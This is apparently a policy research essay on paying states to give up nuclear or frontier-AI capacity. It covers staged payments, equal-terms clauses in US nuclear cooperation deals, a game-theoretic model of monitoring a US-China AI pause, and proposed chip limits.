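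There are good reasons to doubt North Korea's version. Two complete centrifuges and some parts could not have deterred NATO, and Libya might well have failed to build a bomb by 2011 even if it had kept trying, because the Khan network had been exposed. Gaddafi still had chemical weapons in 2011, including two undeclared stockpiles, and these did not prevent the intervention. The United States had also delivered the sanctions relief it offered in 2003. It intervened because of a civil war that neither side had foreseen when they made the deal.

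A government with an advanced programme has less reason to find Libya's poor progress with centrifuges reassuring, because it wants to know how the payers might treat it once it is weak. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone in Pyongyang who still favoured disarmament would now keep quiet.

Kim Jong Un, who became North Korea's leader later in 2011, has kept making this argument. In September 2025 he said the world knew what the United States does after it makes a country disarm, according to The Diplomat's *Kim Jong Un Says Denuclearization Is Off the Table for North Korea* (2025). In March 2026, after the attack on Iran, he refused to disarm in exchange for economic incentives or security guarantees, according to El País' *Kim Jong-un justifica el refuerzo de su arsenal nuclear* (2026). A Swedish research institute cited in Croucher's *Why Trump Should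 Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man* (2026) estimates that North Korea now has around 60 warheads.

Iran had far more nuclear capacity than Libya, but it was attacked too. *Facing quagmire in Iran, Trump turns to familiar face Kim Jong-un*, by Sanger and Troianovski, quotes the scholar Robert Litwak, who contrasts the American war on Iran with the placating of North Korea, which can strike the United States. A government that mainly fears attack may conclude that it needs finished weapons. Retained capacity is more useful to one that mainly fears not being paid.

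### Retained capacity as security for payment

A renouncing state that doubts it will be paid can keep its breakout capacity until the money arrives, as a seller keeps goods until a customer pays. If it expects the payers to default, it will also want a higher price, but a larger promise doesn't help if they break it.

Suppose the state's capacity is worth 60 to it, removing that capacity is worth 100 to the payers, and they agree on a price of 80. Each side gains 20 if both keep their word. If the state removes all its capacity first and the payers then don't pay, the state loses 60. If the payers pay in full first and the state keeps its capacity, the payers lose 80.

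They could instead split the exchange into two stages. In the first, the payers pay 40 and the state then removes half its capacity. In the second, the state removes the other half and the payers then pay the remaining 40. For simplicity, each half of the capacity is worth the same.

| After this step | State's gain or loss | Payers' gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Payers pay 40 | +40 | −40 |
| State removes half its capacity | +10 | +10 |
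| State removes the other half | −20 | +60 |
| Payers pay the remaining 40 | +20 | +20 |

If the exchange breaks down at any point, the state now loses at most 20 and the payers at most 40. Changing the payments to 30 and 50 would limit each side's loss to 30. If there were ten equal stages and the payers always paid first, they would risk 8 and the state nothing, but inspectors would have to confirm ten removals.

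Staging also reduces the temptation to cheat. After the first payment of 40, the state is 20 better off stopping than completing the deal, so a penalty above 20 would deter it. If it had received all 80 in advance, the penalty would have to exceed 60. The payers could still save 40 by skipping the last payment, when the state has nothing left to withhold. Depositing that money with a third country before the state removes the second half could prevent this.

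Early payment can also lead a state to dismantle more. Suppose the state refuses to risk being worse off than before the deal, even if the payers default. It can remove a third of its capacity after receiving 20, two thirds after 40, and all of it after 60, trusting the payers for the last 20. This works only if the payers cannot take back what they have paid, as with oil that has already arrived. Sanctions relief does not qualify if a president can cancel it.

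The Agreed Framework matched payments to reductions, but in very large steps. The payers would have had to finish an entire reactor before North Korea dismantled anything. They could have offered extra oil or money for the spent fuel in the first few years. Buying it would have left them safer when the deal collapsed, but North Korea might have refused or demanded a high price, because the fuel was its best security.

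At the Hanoi summit in 2019, Kim sought sanctions relief in exchange for closing Yongbyon, his main nuclear complex, according to Hindustan Times' *Will Donald Trump get to meet Kim Jong Un again?*. The Diplomat reports that Trump demanded immediate and complete denuclearisation in exchange for immediate and complete relief. In a single exchange of that size, at least one side has to risk everything at once. But relief for Yongbyon alone would have left North Korea with its existing weapons, so the Americans had reason to fear granting most of the relief for a small part of the capacity.

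In a staged bargain over frontier AI, a state could hand over chips in batches as payments arrive, since chips are easier to divide than a reactor. But chips are worse security against slow payers, because they become obsolete. North Korea's spent fuel could still yield plutonium after eight years in storage, while AI chips of that age would be worth very little. A state that kept chips as security would therefore need to be paid in full within a few years, or to receive more of the money at the start.

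## The Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia: different terms for the same capacity

Iran, North Korea and Libya bargained as adversaries of the United States, under sanctions or the threat of force. Washington has also bargained with friendly governments over enrichment and reprocessing, offering nuclear trade in return. It has given them very different terms, and each can see much of what the others received.

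### What a nuclear cooperation agreement exchanges

Under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, a country needs a nuclear cooperation agreement before it can receive American reactors or nuclear fuel. The United States has 26 of these "123 agreements", covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The Arms Control Association (2026) lists nine conditions the law sets for these agreements. For instance, partners without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of all their nuclear material and must not use anything they receive for military purposes. If one of them tests a nuclear bomb, the United States can demand its exports back.

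A partner also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess any material it obtained through the agreement. This condition applies only to that material, so it does not stop a country from enriching other uranium in its own plant. A promise never to enrich or reprocess at all, which members of Congress call the "gold standard", is a much larger concession.

The United States can consent case by case, which lets it refuse when relations worsen, or in advance, which lets a state build a plant knowing that it will be allowed to use it. Two states with a route to reprocessing may therefore differ considerably in latency.

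### The Emirati renunciation

The United Arab Emirates accepted the gold standard in 2009. It had no enrichment or reprocessing plant to close, so it gave up only the option to build one. It had already announced this decision in a March 2008 policy paper. A later nuclear agreement with Japan, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to that commitment.

A policy paper is easy to reverse. In January 2009 the two governments added a binding version to meet objections to the deal (Wasson, 2009, *White House Signs Nuclear Cooperation Agreement With UAE*). The United States may end its cooperation if the Emirates "possesses sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2018). In return, the Emirates gained access to American reactors and fuel. Washington hoped to win contracts for American companies and to draw the Emirates away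 from Iran.

The agreement also requires the Emirates' terms to be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If a neighbour gets better terms, the Emirates can ask to revise its own, but the United States must agree to any change.

### What equal terms cost the payers

The earlier model gives a rough idea of what such a clause could cost. Suppose the payers have bought complete dismantlement from one state for 125, and so gain 25. A neighbour with an equally valuable option then offers a deal that leaves it a breakout time of twelve months. The deal is worth 95 to the payers. If the two sides split the surplus equally, the price is about 62.5, and the payers would gain about 32.

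The first state can now ask for more if it has an equal-terms clause. If the clause applies to each term separately, the state may keep the same capacity as its neighbour while still collecting its 125, and its promise is then worth only 95 to the payers. If the clause applies to the package as a whole, the state needs only about 7 more to be equal, because its neighbour's money and capacity are together worth a little over 132.

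| Situation | Payers' gain from the first state | Payers' gain from the neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal with the neighbour | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Deal with the neighbour, no equal-terms clause | 25 | 32 | 57 |
| Clause comparing whole packages | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Clause comparing term by term | −30 | 32 | 2 |

With the term-by-term clause, the payers are better off refusing a deal with the neighbour, even though that deal would benefit both sides if the first state did not exist. The clause also requires the payers to let the first state keep extra capacity without a cut in its payment. The first state would have accepted a cut of up to 70 to keep that capacity, and the payers would have needed a cut of only 55. The Emirati wording could arguably support either comparison.

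The cost grows with the number of earlier deals that contain such clauses. If five states had them, one generous agreement would cost the payers 55 for each of them.

Payers can still have good reasons to offer the clause. It lets a state sign now instead of holding out for fear that its neighbours will get better terms later. It also helps payers refuse better terms to later applicants, who know that granting them would be expensive. Payers lose that second advantage once they make an exception.

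### Japan and South Korea

Japan received advance consent to reprocess spent fuel for its civilian power programme. It now has tons of separated plutonium, as Ford notes. The IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for one bomb, so each metric ton could supply about 125. By the measure negotiators used for Iran, Japan's breakout time is zero, because it already has the material. It would still have to divert the plutonium, which inspectors monitor, and build the weapon.

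South Korea is also an American ally with a large nuclear industry, but its terms were narrower. According to the Arms Control Association, its agreement with the United States allowed it to enrich uranium to less than 20 per cent only if a high-level commission of the two governments approved, and the United States long opposed South Korean enrichment. Trump dropped that opposition in November 2025, and the two governments have since been negotiating the scope of a South Korean enrichment programme, which will not use American technology. The agreement already contained this route, so South Korea's prospects improved because an American president changed policy, and a later president could reverse that change before a plant is running.

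### The Saudi agreement in December 2026

Saudi Arabia also wanted enrichment, and its talks with the United States lasted more than a decade. Successive American governments asked it to renounce enrichment and reprocessing and to accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets IAEA inspectors visit more sites and investigate suspected secret ones. Saudi Arabia refused. The Trump administration dropped both demands, and the two countries' energy ministers signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026.

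The US-Saudi nuclear agreement allows Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium only under certain conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's description of the text. The two governments will first spend two years on a joint study. Saudi Arabia may then enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing. Enrichment would be limited to 5 per cent, or up to 20 per cent after a second study. Other accounts of the agreement conflict. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) says it allows the kingdom to enrich uranium, while Trump has said it does not.

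The United States could build and run an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, keeping the centrifuges out of Saudi hands. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, doubts that Washington could stop the know-how from leaking or protect the plant in a war. She also cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study concludes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free to pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. If that is right, an American refusal would bind Saudi Arabia for only ten years. The provision may be in one of two side letters that the administration has kept classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much restraint the United States has obtained.

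In place of the Additional Protocol, the two governments agreed on extra inspections at sites where they work together, which IAEA inspectors could visit at 24 hours' notice. But the Arms Control Association thinks inspectors would have no right to visit undeclared sites, and uranium mines that Saudi Arabia runs alone would probably fall outside the arrangement. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, considers the provisions satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. The United States relaxed its demands on both inspection and breakout time, when weaker inspection should have led it to insist on a longer breakout time.

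The agreement was not yet in force on 3 December. Trump submitted it to Congress on 24 August, and the 90-day review period began on 14 September. The agreement can take effect when the review ends in mid-December unless both chambers pass a resolution against it, which Trump could veto. The Senate had not yet voted, and WPXI reports that congressional aides expected a close result.

After the review, the two governments must still exchange diplomatic letters. Trump also insists that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the pact's text does not mention them. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* reports that the two senators leading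 the opposition promised to keep trying to stop the pact or add restrictions to it. Saudi Arabia therefore faces some of the same doubt about American promises as Iran did, though with far less at stake so far.

### Why the terms differ

Existing capacity explains part of the difference between Japan and the Emirates. Japan already had a working reprocessing plant, at Tokai, when it negotiated its 1988 agreement with the United States. It would have demanded a lot in return for closing the plant, whereas the Emirates only had to promise not to build one. Existing capacity cannot explain the Saudi terms, because Saudi Arabia, like the Emirates, has no means of producing bomb material.

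Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence. They have less need of a bomb while that protection lasts, and would risk losing it if they built one. Ford suggests that Japan's latency may even be useful, because it might help deter China. If the US government agrees, a Japanese promise to give up reprocessing would be of little value to it, or even against its interests.

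Saudi Arabia is concerned with a different rival, Iran. In 2018 its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". A Saudi enrichment plant would make that threat more believable, and Iran could cite the plant as a reason to keep its own.

Good inspections can offset some of this risk. Argentina and Brazil obtained American agreements without the Additional Protocol, but they already had a joint system to track each other's nuclear material. Saudi Arabia has no such system with its neighbours. Alexander Bollfrass, a nuclear expert in London, told the Associated Press (*US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement*, 2026) that Washington's willingness to transfer such sensitive technology with so little oversight was revolutionary. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear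 weapons.

Commercial weight probably explains more of the Saudi terms than anything else. The planned reactors are worth tens of billions of dollars and would benefit the American manufacturer Westinghouse. Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia instead, but the Arms Control Association doubts that either would supply enrichment technology. Both belong to a group of exporters whose non-binding guidelines discourage such sales, and Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life. The American gains are uncertain too. The United States made a similar deal with India in 2008, and no American company has sold a reactor there since.

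### The charge of discrimination

Governments and politicians on several sides object to unequal terms. Iran has long argued that it should not face restrictions that other countries escape. US Representative Brad Sherman said that Congress should approve the Saudi deal only if it has the same safeguards as the Emirati one, according to WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*. The usual reply is that the danger depends on who holds the technology. Senator John Cornyn called the comparison between Saudi Arabia and Iran "a false equivalency". Ford also rejects Iran's claim to a right to enrich, so in his view denying a state the technology does not deprive it of anything it was owed.

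The reply is convincing when it compares Japan with Iran, because inspectors can no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. It is much weaker when it compares Saudi Arabia with the Emirates. The Emirates renounced enrichment before signing an agreement, while Saudi Arabia has threatened to build a bomb and still stands to get more technology with less inspection. Risk would justify stricter terms for Saudi Arabia, so its better terms look more like a reward for bargaining power.

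The Saudi deal could give the Emirates grounds to invoke their clause, although they might reasonably wait to see whether Washington ever approves a Saudi plant. Governments without such a clause can also compare their terms with Saudi Arabia's. Trump has suggested that Iran suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, but the Arms Control Association expects Iran to resist a long suspension if Saudi Arabia might have the technology within two years.

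### Separate prices for many AI bargains

If many states renounced frontier AI, the payers could save a lot by pricing each state's latency separately. Suppose one state has an option worth 100 and ten others each have an option worth 50. For a breakout time of 26 months, the first would want 54 and the others 27 each, so all eleven promises would cost 324. Paying every state 54 would cost 594.

Once the ten cheaper states learned what the first had received, they could threaten to leave unless they got the same. If all of them succeeded, the saving of 270 would be gone. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this for long. Confidential letters can hide payments, but a state's remaining chips are harder to hide if international inspectors count them. The Saudi side letters have also made even some Republican senators suspicious of the deal.

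The payers could instead publish a single schedule of payments for each breakout time and let every state choose from it. States would still get different terms, but none could say that the payers had denied it an offer they made to a neighbour. However, the payers would give many states more than their floor.

An equal-terms clause that compares whole packages would cost less, if the parties could agree on what retained capacity is worth. The payers should also reserve the right to satisfy the clause with money. A state that had already shipped its chips abroad could then receive a further payment when its neighbour got a better deal, without any change to its breakout time.

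## A US-China pause: a model in which the time to respond shrinks

A schedule of payments for each breakout time works only if breakout time stays roughly where the parties set it. In a US-China pause, it would probably shrink. Both countries would want to keep building data centres, if only to run their existing models, and the new chips would shorten any later breakout. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how long such a pause could last. His scenario comes from Plan A, a proposed deal in which, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries pause research on AI capabilities but keep adding data centres.

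The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. They agree to stop advancing their frontier models for 36 months, while their safety research continues and their computing power grows. Either could break out in secret. The follower resembles a renouncing state that has kept a great deal of breakout capacity, and its breakout time is the time it would need to pass a leader that is still observing the pause.

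### Why the same gap takes less time to close

The starting figures are AI forecasters' judgements from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

Catching up takes longer than the lead suggests because the follower makes most of its progress by copying, which slows as the gap closes. It copies, for example, by training on the output of American models or using American algorithms.

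A simplified version of the model shows the effect. Suppose the gap is 100 points, and the follower at first closes 16.7 points a month, 13.3 by copying and 3.4 through its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But when only 50 points remain, copying adds just 6.7 a month, and near the end the follower has little more than its own 3.4. If it copies a share k of the remaining gap each month, and u is its initial speed from copying divided by its speed from its own research, then:

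months to catch up = ln(1 + u)/k

Here u is 13.3/3.4, or 3.9, and k is 0.133, which gives twelve months.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower's own research would therefore be twice as fast after one year of the pause and four times as fast after two. The follower would still be 100 points behind, so an inspector who compared the two countries' best models would see no change over those two years. At the start of a breakout, copying would still add 13.3 points a month, but the follower's own research would add 6.8 after one year of the pause or 13.6 after two, instead of 3.4. The formula then gives 8.1 months after one year and 5.1 after two. His full model, in which computing power also grows during the breakout and better models speed up research, gives 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 after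 one year and 5.74 after two.

Computing power may grow more slowly than this. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If each country's total grew at that rate, the simplified formula would give a breakout time after two years of about seven months instead of five.

The countries could also agree to stop the growth. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which raises a similar worry through a different argument, suggests banning new data centres and chip factories and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. In Gan's model, breakout time would then stay constant while the frontier was frozen. The drawback, according to Forethought, is that large models with reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller, more efficient models without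 it.

The model makes a strong assumption in treating a breakout as a success once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation, a leader that did nothing for the full 36 months would fall behind but would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower would have nobody to copy, and its own research would run at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The leader therefore has reason to fear a breakout only if even a temporary lead would benefit the follower, perhaps by letting it attack before the leader recovered.

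### What each country stands to gain

In the model, survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control over the future is worth another 4. If both countries comply or both race, they share control equally. Racing costs more than pausing and makes a catastrophe more likely.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Value if the country survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries comply | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
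| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the value multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, minus the cost. If both comply, for example, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are illustrative.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing: it gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both would therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a pause that held.

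The two countries therefore meet at public review dates to decide whether to continue the pause. The leader proposes a monitoring level m, again the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country's payoff falls by 27m, and each then chooses whether to comply. A country that learns of a breakout in time can restart its own programme, which leaves both with the racing payoff of 1.0. Waiting would give it only 0.6, so its threat to restart is believable.

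### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Let w be the response window in months. In the main example the leader can restart immediately, so its response window for a follower's breakout is the follower's whole breakout time. The chance that nobody discovers the breakout within the window is e^(−mw). A country that breaks out gets 3.2 in that case and 1.0 otherwise, so it does at least as well by complying if:

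3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

The cost of monitoring drops out because the country pays it either way. Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, so the monitoring level must satisfy:

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w

The general condition is m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w, where C is the payoff from cooperation, T is the payoff from an unanswered breakout and R is the payoff from a race.

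Monitoring can also cost too much. A country accepts only if it does at least as well as it would in a race, so 2.5 − 27m must be at least 1.0:

m ≤ (C − R)/27 = 1.5/27 = 0.0556

The two limits are equal when the response window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's breakout time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Cost to each country | Payoff after monitoring |
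|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but doing so would lower each country's payoff by 1.80. Cooperation yields only 1.5 more than racing, so both would let the pause end even though neither had cheated. Before then, staying within the two limits makes a pause possible but does not guarantee one, because both governments will race if each expects the other to break out.

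In this model, a breakout can be deterred even if it would probably succeed. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time (1.5/2.2). The follower complies only because the gamble is not worth taking on average. A government that feared for its independence would want much better odds, but it could not buy them at this price. Even if each country spent the full 1.5 on monitoring at the very start, when the window is longest, a breakout would succeed 51 per cent of the time.

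The cost of 27m covers only resources, such as inspectors and equipment. Gan notes that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can itself threaten a country's security. For example, if inspectors learn where a country keeps its chips, a rival could use that information to bomb the sites. If governments count that danger, the cost of monitoring is higher than the model assumes.

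### Cheaper monitoring and closer rivals

Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the shortest workable window to 3.45 months and lets the pause continue until month 31.8. By then the scheduled end is so close that the leader would restart before a breakout could succeed, and the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost raises the shortest workable window to 13.79 months, and since the follower could break out in 12 months, the pause could never begin.

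Slow responses also shorten the pause. If the leader needs one month to restart after a discovery, the last workable review moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If the leader needs two months, it moves to month 10.9.

The payoffs matter just as much. Suppose full control is worth 3 to each country instead of 4. Repeating the calculation gives payoffs of 2.05 for cooperation, 2.4 for an unanswered breakout and 0.7 for a race. The shortest workable window falls to 4.6 months, so the pause could last until about month 30. A disagreement over whether full control is worth 3 or 4 therefore moves the end date by nearly a year.

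A follower with as much computing power as the leader would be much more dangerous. Gan calculates that it could catch up from six months behind in 4.4 months, without relying on copying. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no pause could start at the original monitoring cost. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could start, but by his formula it would last only about five months.

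China is far from that position, though perhaps not as far as the main example assumes. In that example, the follower's own research runs at the speed that 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two data centres are weak evidence about national totals, but if those totals had the same ratio, the follower's own research would run at about 26 per cent of the leader's speed, because research speed grows with the square root of computing power. In the closest case that Gan reports, where the follower's research runs at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, the follower starts with a breakout time of 9.1 months and the pause can last only until month 8.

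If the countries had equally good models as well as equal computing power, any secret advance would immediately put one of them ahead. How long a pause could last would then depend on how large a lead would be decisive. A pause could last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead were equal to twelve months of full-speed progress, but no pause would be possible if six months were enough.

### Adding a payment for compliance

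Neither country pays the other in Gan's paper. The extension below adds a payment to his model and is not his work, although it uses his numbers. The leader pays the follower an amount b at the end of each review period if the follower has complied, but a leader that breaks out keeps the money.

Compliance by both countries is now worth 2.5 + b to the follower and 2.5 − b to the leader, while the other payoffs stay the same. The monitoring level has to meet three conditions:

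- **The follower prefers to comply:** m ≥ ln(2.2/(1.5 + b))/w
- **The leader prefers to comply:** m ≥ ln(2.2/(1.5 − b))/12
- **The leader accepts the deal:** m ≤ (1.5 − b)/27

The 12 is the number of months in which the follower could respond to a breakout by the leader, and Gan holds it fixed throughout the pause. The follower also has to accept the deal, but it always will if the leader does, because it pays the same for monitoring and receives b.

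At month 24, the response window for a breakout by the follower is 5.74 months, and without a payment the pause fails. A payment of 0.152 is just enough to restore it:

monitoring needed to deter the follower = ln(2.2/1.652)/5.74 = 0.0499

most monitoring the leader will accept = 1.348/27 = 0.0499

| Payment b | Needed to deter the follower | Needed to deter the leader | Most the leader accepts | Does the pause hold at month 24? |
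|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0667 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.0555 | 0.0377 | 0.0519 | No |
| 0.152 | 0.0499 | 0.0408 | 0.0499 | Just |
| 0.20 | 0.0449 | 0.0438 | 0.0481 | Yes |
| 0.242 | 0.0407 | 0.0466 | 0.0466 | Just |
| 0.30 | 0.0350 | 0.0505 | 0.0444 | No |

If the gain of 1.5 from cooperation stood for $150 billion, the smallest payment that works would be about $15 billion. The leader would prefer to pay more. At the minimum of 0.152, it does no better than in a race, but each additional 0.01 it pays saves each country nearly 0.03 in monitoring, because a follower with more to lose needs less watching. The leader does best by paying about 0.21, which leaves it with 1.10 and the follower with 1.51.

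If the payment is above 0.242, the monitoring needed to deter the leader exceeds the most the leader will accept. The more the leader has to pay for a successful pause, the more it gains from breaking out and keeping the money, so deterring it takes more monitoring. A larger payment also reduces the monitoring it will accept. At 0.242, the level needed, ln(2.2/1.258)/12, and the most the leader will accept, 1.258/27, are both 0.0466.

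That maximum payment also determines the shortest window in which a deal is possible:

shortest window = ln(2.2/1.742)/0.0466 = 5.0 months

The paper's breakout times suggest that the follower would reach that point in month 27 or 28, so payment can extend the pause by eight or nine months. After that, no payment of this kind is enough to sustain it unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

The smallest payment that works rises with latency, unlike the floor price in the simpler pricing model. It is zero while the window is 6.9 months or longer, 0.12 at six months and 0.24 at five. Between month 19 and month 24 the follower gives up nothing more, but it becomes better able to break out. A real bargain would have to compensate the state for what it gives up and also outweigh its temptation to break out, so a payment schedule that fell as latency rose could underpay the states with the most capacity.

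The cap of 0.242 would disappear if a third country held the money and passed it to a compliant follower whatever the leader did. The leader would then save nothing by breaking out, and the monitoring needed to deter it would stay at 0.0319. The leader could promise up to about 0.64. At that level the shortest workable window would in theory fall below one month, but the leader would gain nothing from the deal and would have to restart almost instantly. More usefully, a payment of about 0.32 held by the third country would allow a pause to begin even with a follower that had equal computing power.

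These results depend heavily on the fixed twelve-month window for a breakout by the leader. The leader's computing power grows during the pause too, so its breakouts should also become faster. Gan considers a case in which a decisive advantage takes a fixed amount of progress, equal to what the leader could make in twelve months at the start of the pause. The leader is then tempted to break out at month 12.4, which ends the pause while the follower is still content to comply. Paying the follower would make the pause less valuable to the leader and end it sooner, so any payment would have to go from the follower to the leader.

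The countries could instead agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, mainly because the follower would otherwise do less. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6 for both countries and lets the pause last until month 25.5. Unlike a payment, safety research makes both countries less tempted to break out. Adding a payment of about 0.17 would be enough to extend the pause to month 31.8, after which the scheduled restart would come before any breakout could succeed.

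### When restarting is too dangerous

Gan assumes in the game that a race carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. In his simulation of the scenario from which he takes his other inputs, the chance is 80 per cent if both countries race from the start and 2.3 per cent if they complete the 36-month pause.

At 80 per cent, the leader would not restart development in response to a breakout. Restarting would recover half of the control over the future, a share worth 2, but the leader would have only a 20 per cent chance of surviving, so the expected gain would be 0.4. The extra cost of development alone would be 0.6. A follower that understood this could break out without fearing a restart, however good the inspectors were.

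Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and restarting becomes worthwhile after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation is then sustainable in the model only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The agreement would need something else to sustain it in its first six months, when the follower's breakout time is longest.

A lower estimate of the danger does not make the pause viable. If full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, a race carries 28 per cent. The leader would be willing to restart development from the first day, but avoiding a race would be worth less to both countries. They would support a pause only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

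Other threatened responses have the same weakness. Forethought considers a deal in which each country could destroy the other's data centres after a violation, but doubts that a government would do so if it expected to lose its own in return. A threat to stop payments is more credible, because stopping them saves the leader money. But if the follower feared no other response, it would comply only if paid at least 0.7 (3.2 minus 2.5). That is nearly three times what the leader could offer if it kept the money after a breakout, and slightly more than it could offer even if a third country held the funds.

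## How much capacity current AI proposals would leave

Governments have not adopted any of the current proposals for limiting frontier AI, and few of the proposals state a breakout time. Their limits on chips and training give some idea of one, but it varies widely between proposals. One would leave a state's unmonitored users with clusters of at most 16 chips, while another expects that a cheating government could hide more than a million chips.

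### A limit of 16 chips

The strictest limits come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that fears human extinction if anyone soon builds superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site.

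By the chip formula, 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second:

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) = 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

The same cluster could finish a run of 10²² FLOP in 18 days. Its owner could therefore do small experiments without asking anyone, but would need years to reach the banned scale in secret.

Someone who could link ten such clusters without losing speed would cut those five years to six months, and the chips would cost about $5 million. Still, 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the frontier. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much, and even the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous model. They also want to halt training before such a model exists, because after that governments would have to control how people use AI as well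 as how they train it.

The agreement would allow far more chips at monitored sites, where they could keep running existing models. The renouncing state in the earlier example could keep all 10,000 of its remaining chips this way. If it expelled the inspectors, it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, although a training run the size of Grok 4's would take four years. Scher and colleagues concede that the surviving chips may make breakout time too short. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of today's models. The agreement relies instead on good inspection and on governments willing to enforce the ban.

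### Why the agreement also restricts research

Better algorithms would steadily weaken a limit on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, the same rate assumed earlier. At that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match Grok 4 in less than six years. To keep the original level of protection, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and two after two years, and would eventually have to inspect home computers.

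Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Another jump of that size would reduce the five-year run on 16 chips to about eight months. A different approach to AI might need far less computing still.

The coalition would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, listen to whistleblowers, and check that monitored training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Work on specific applications such as self-driving cars could continue. The renouncing state's engineers would keep what they knew when the agreement was signed but could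 not lawfully add to it.

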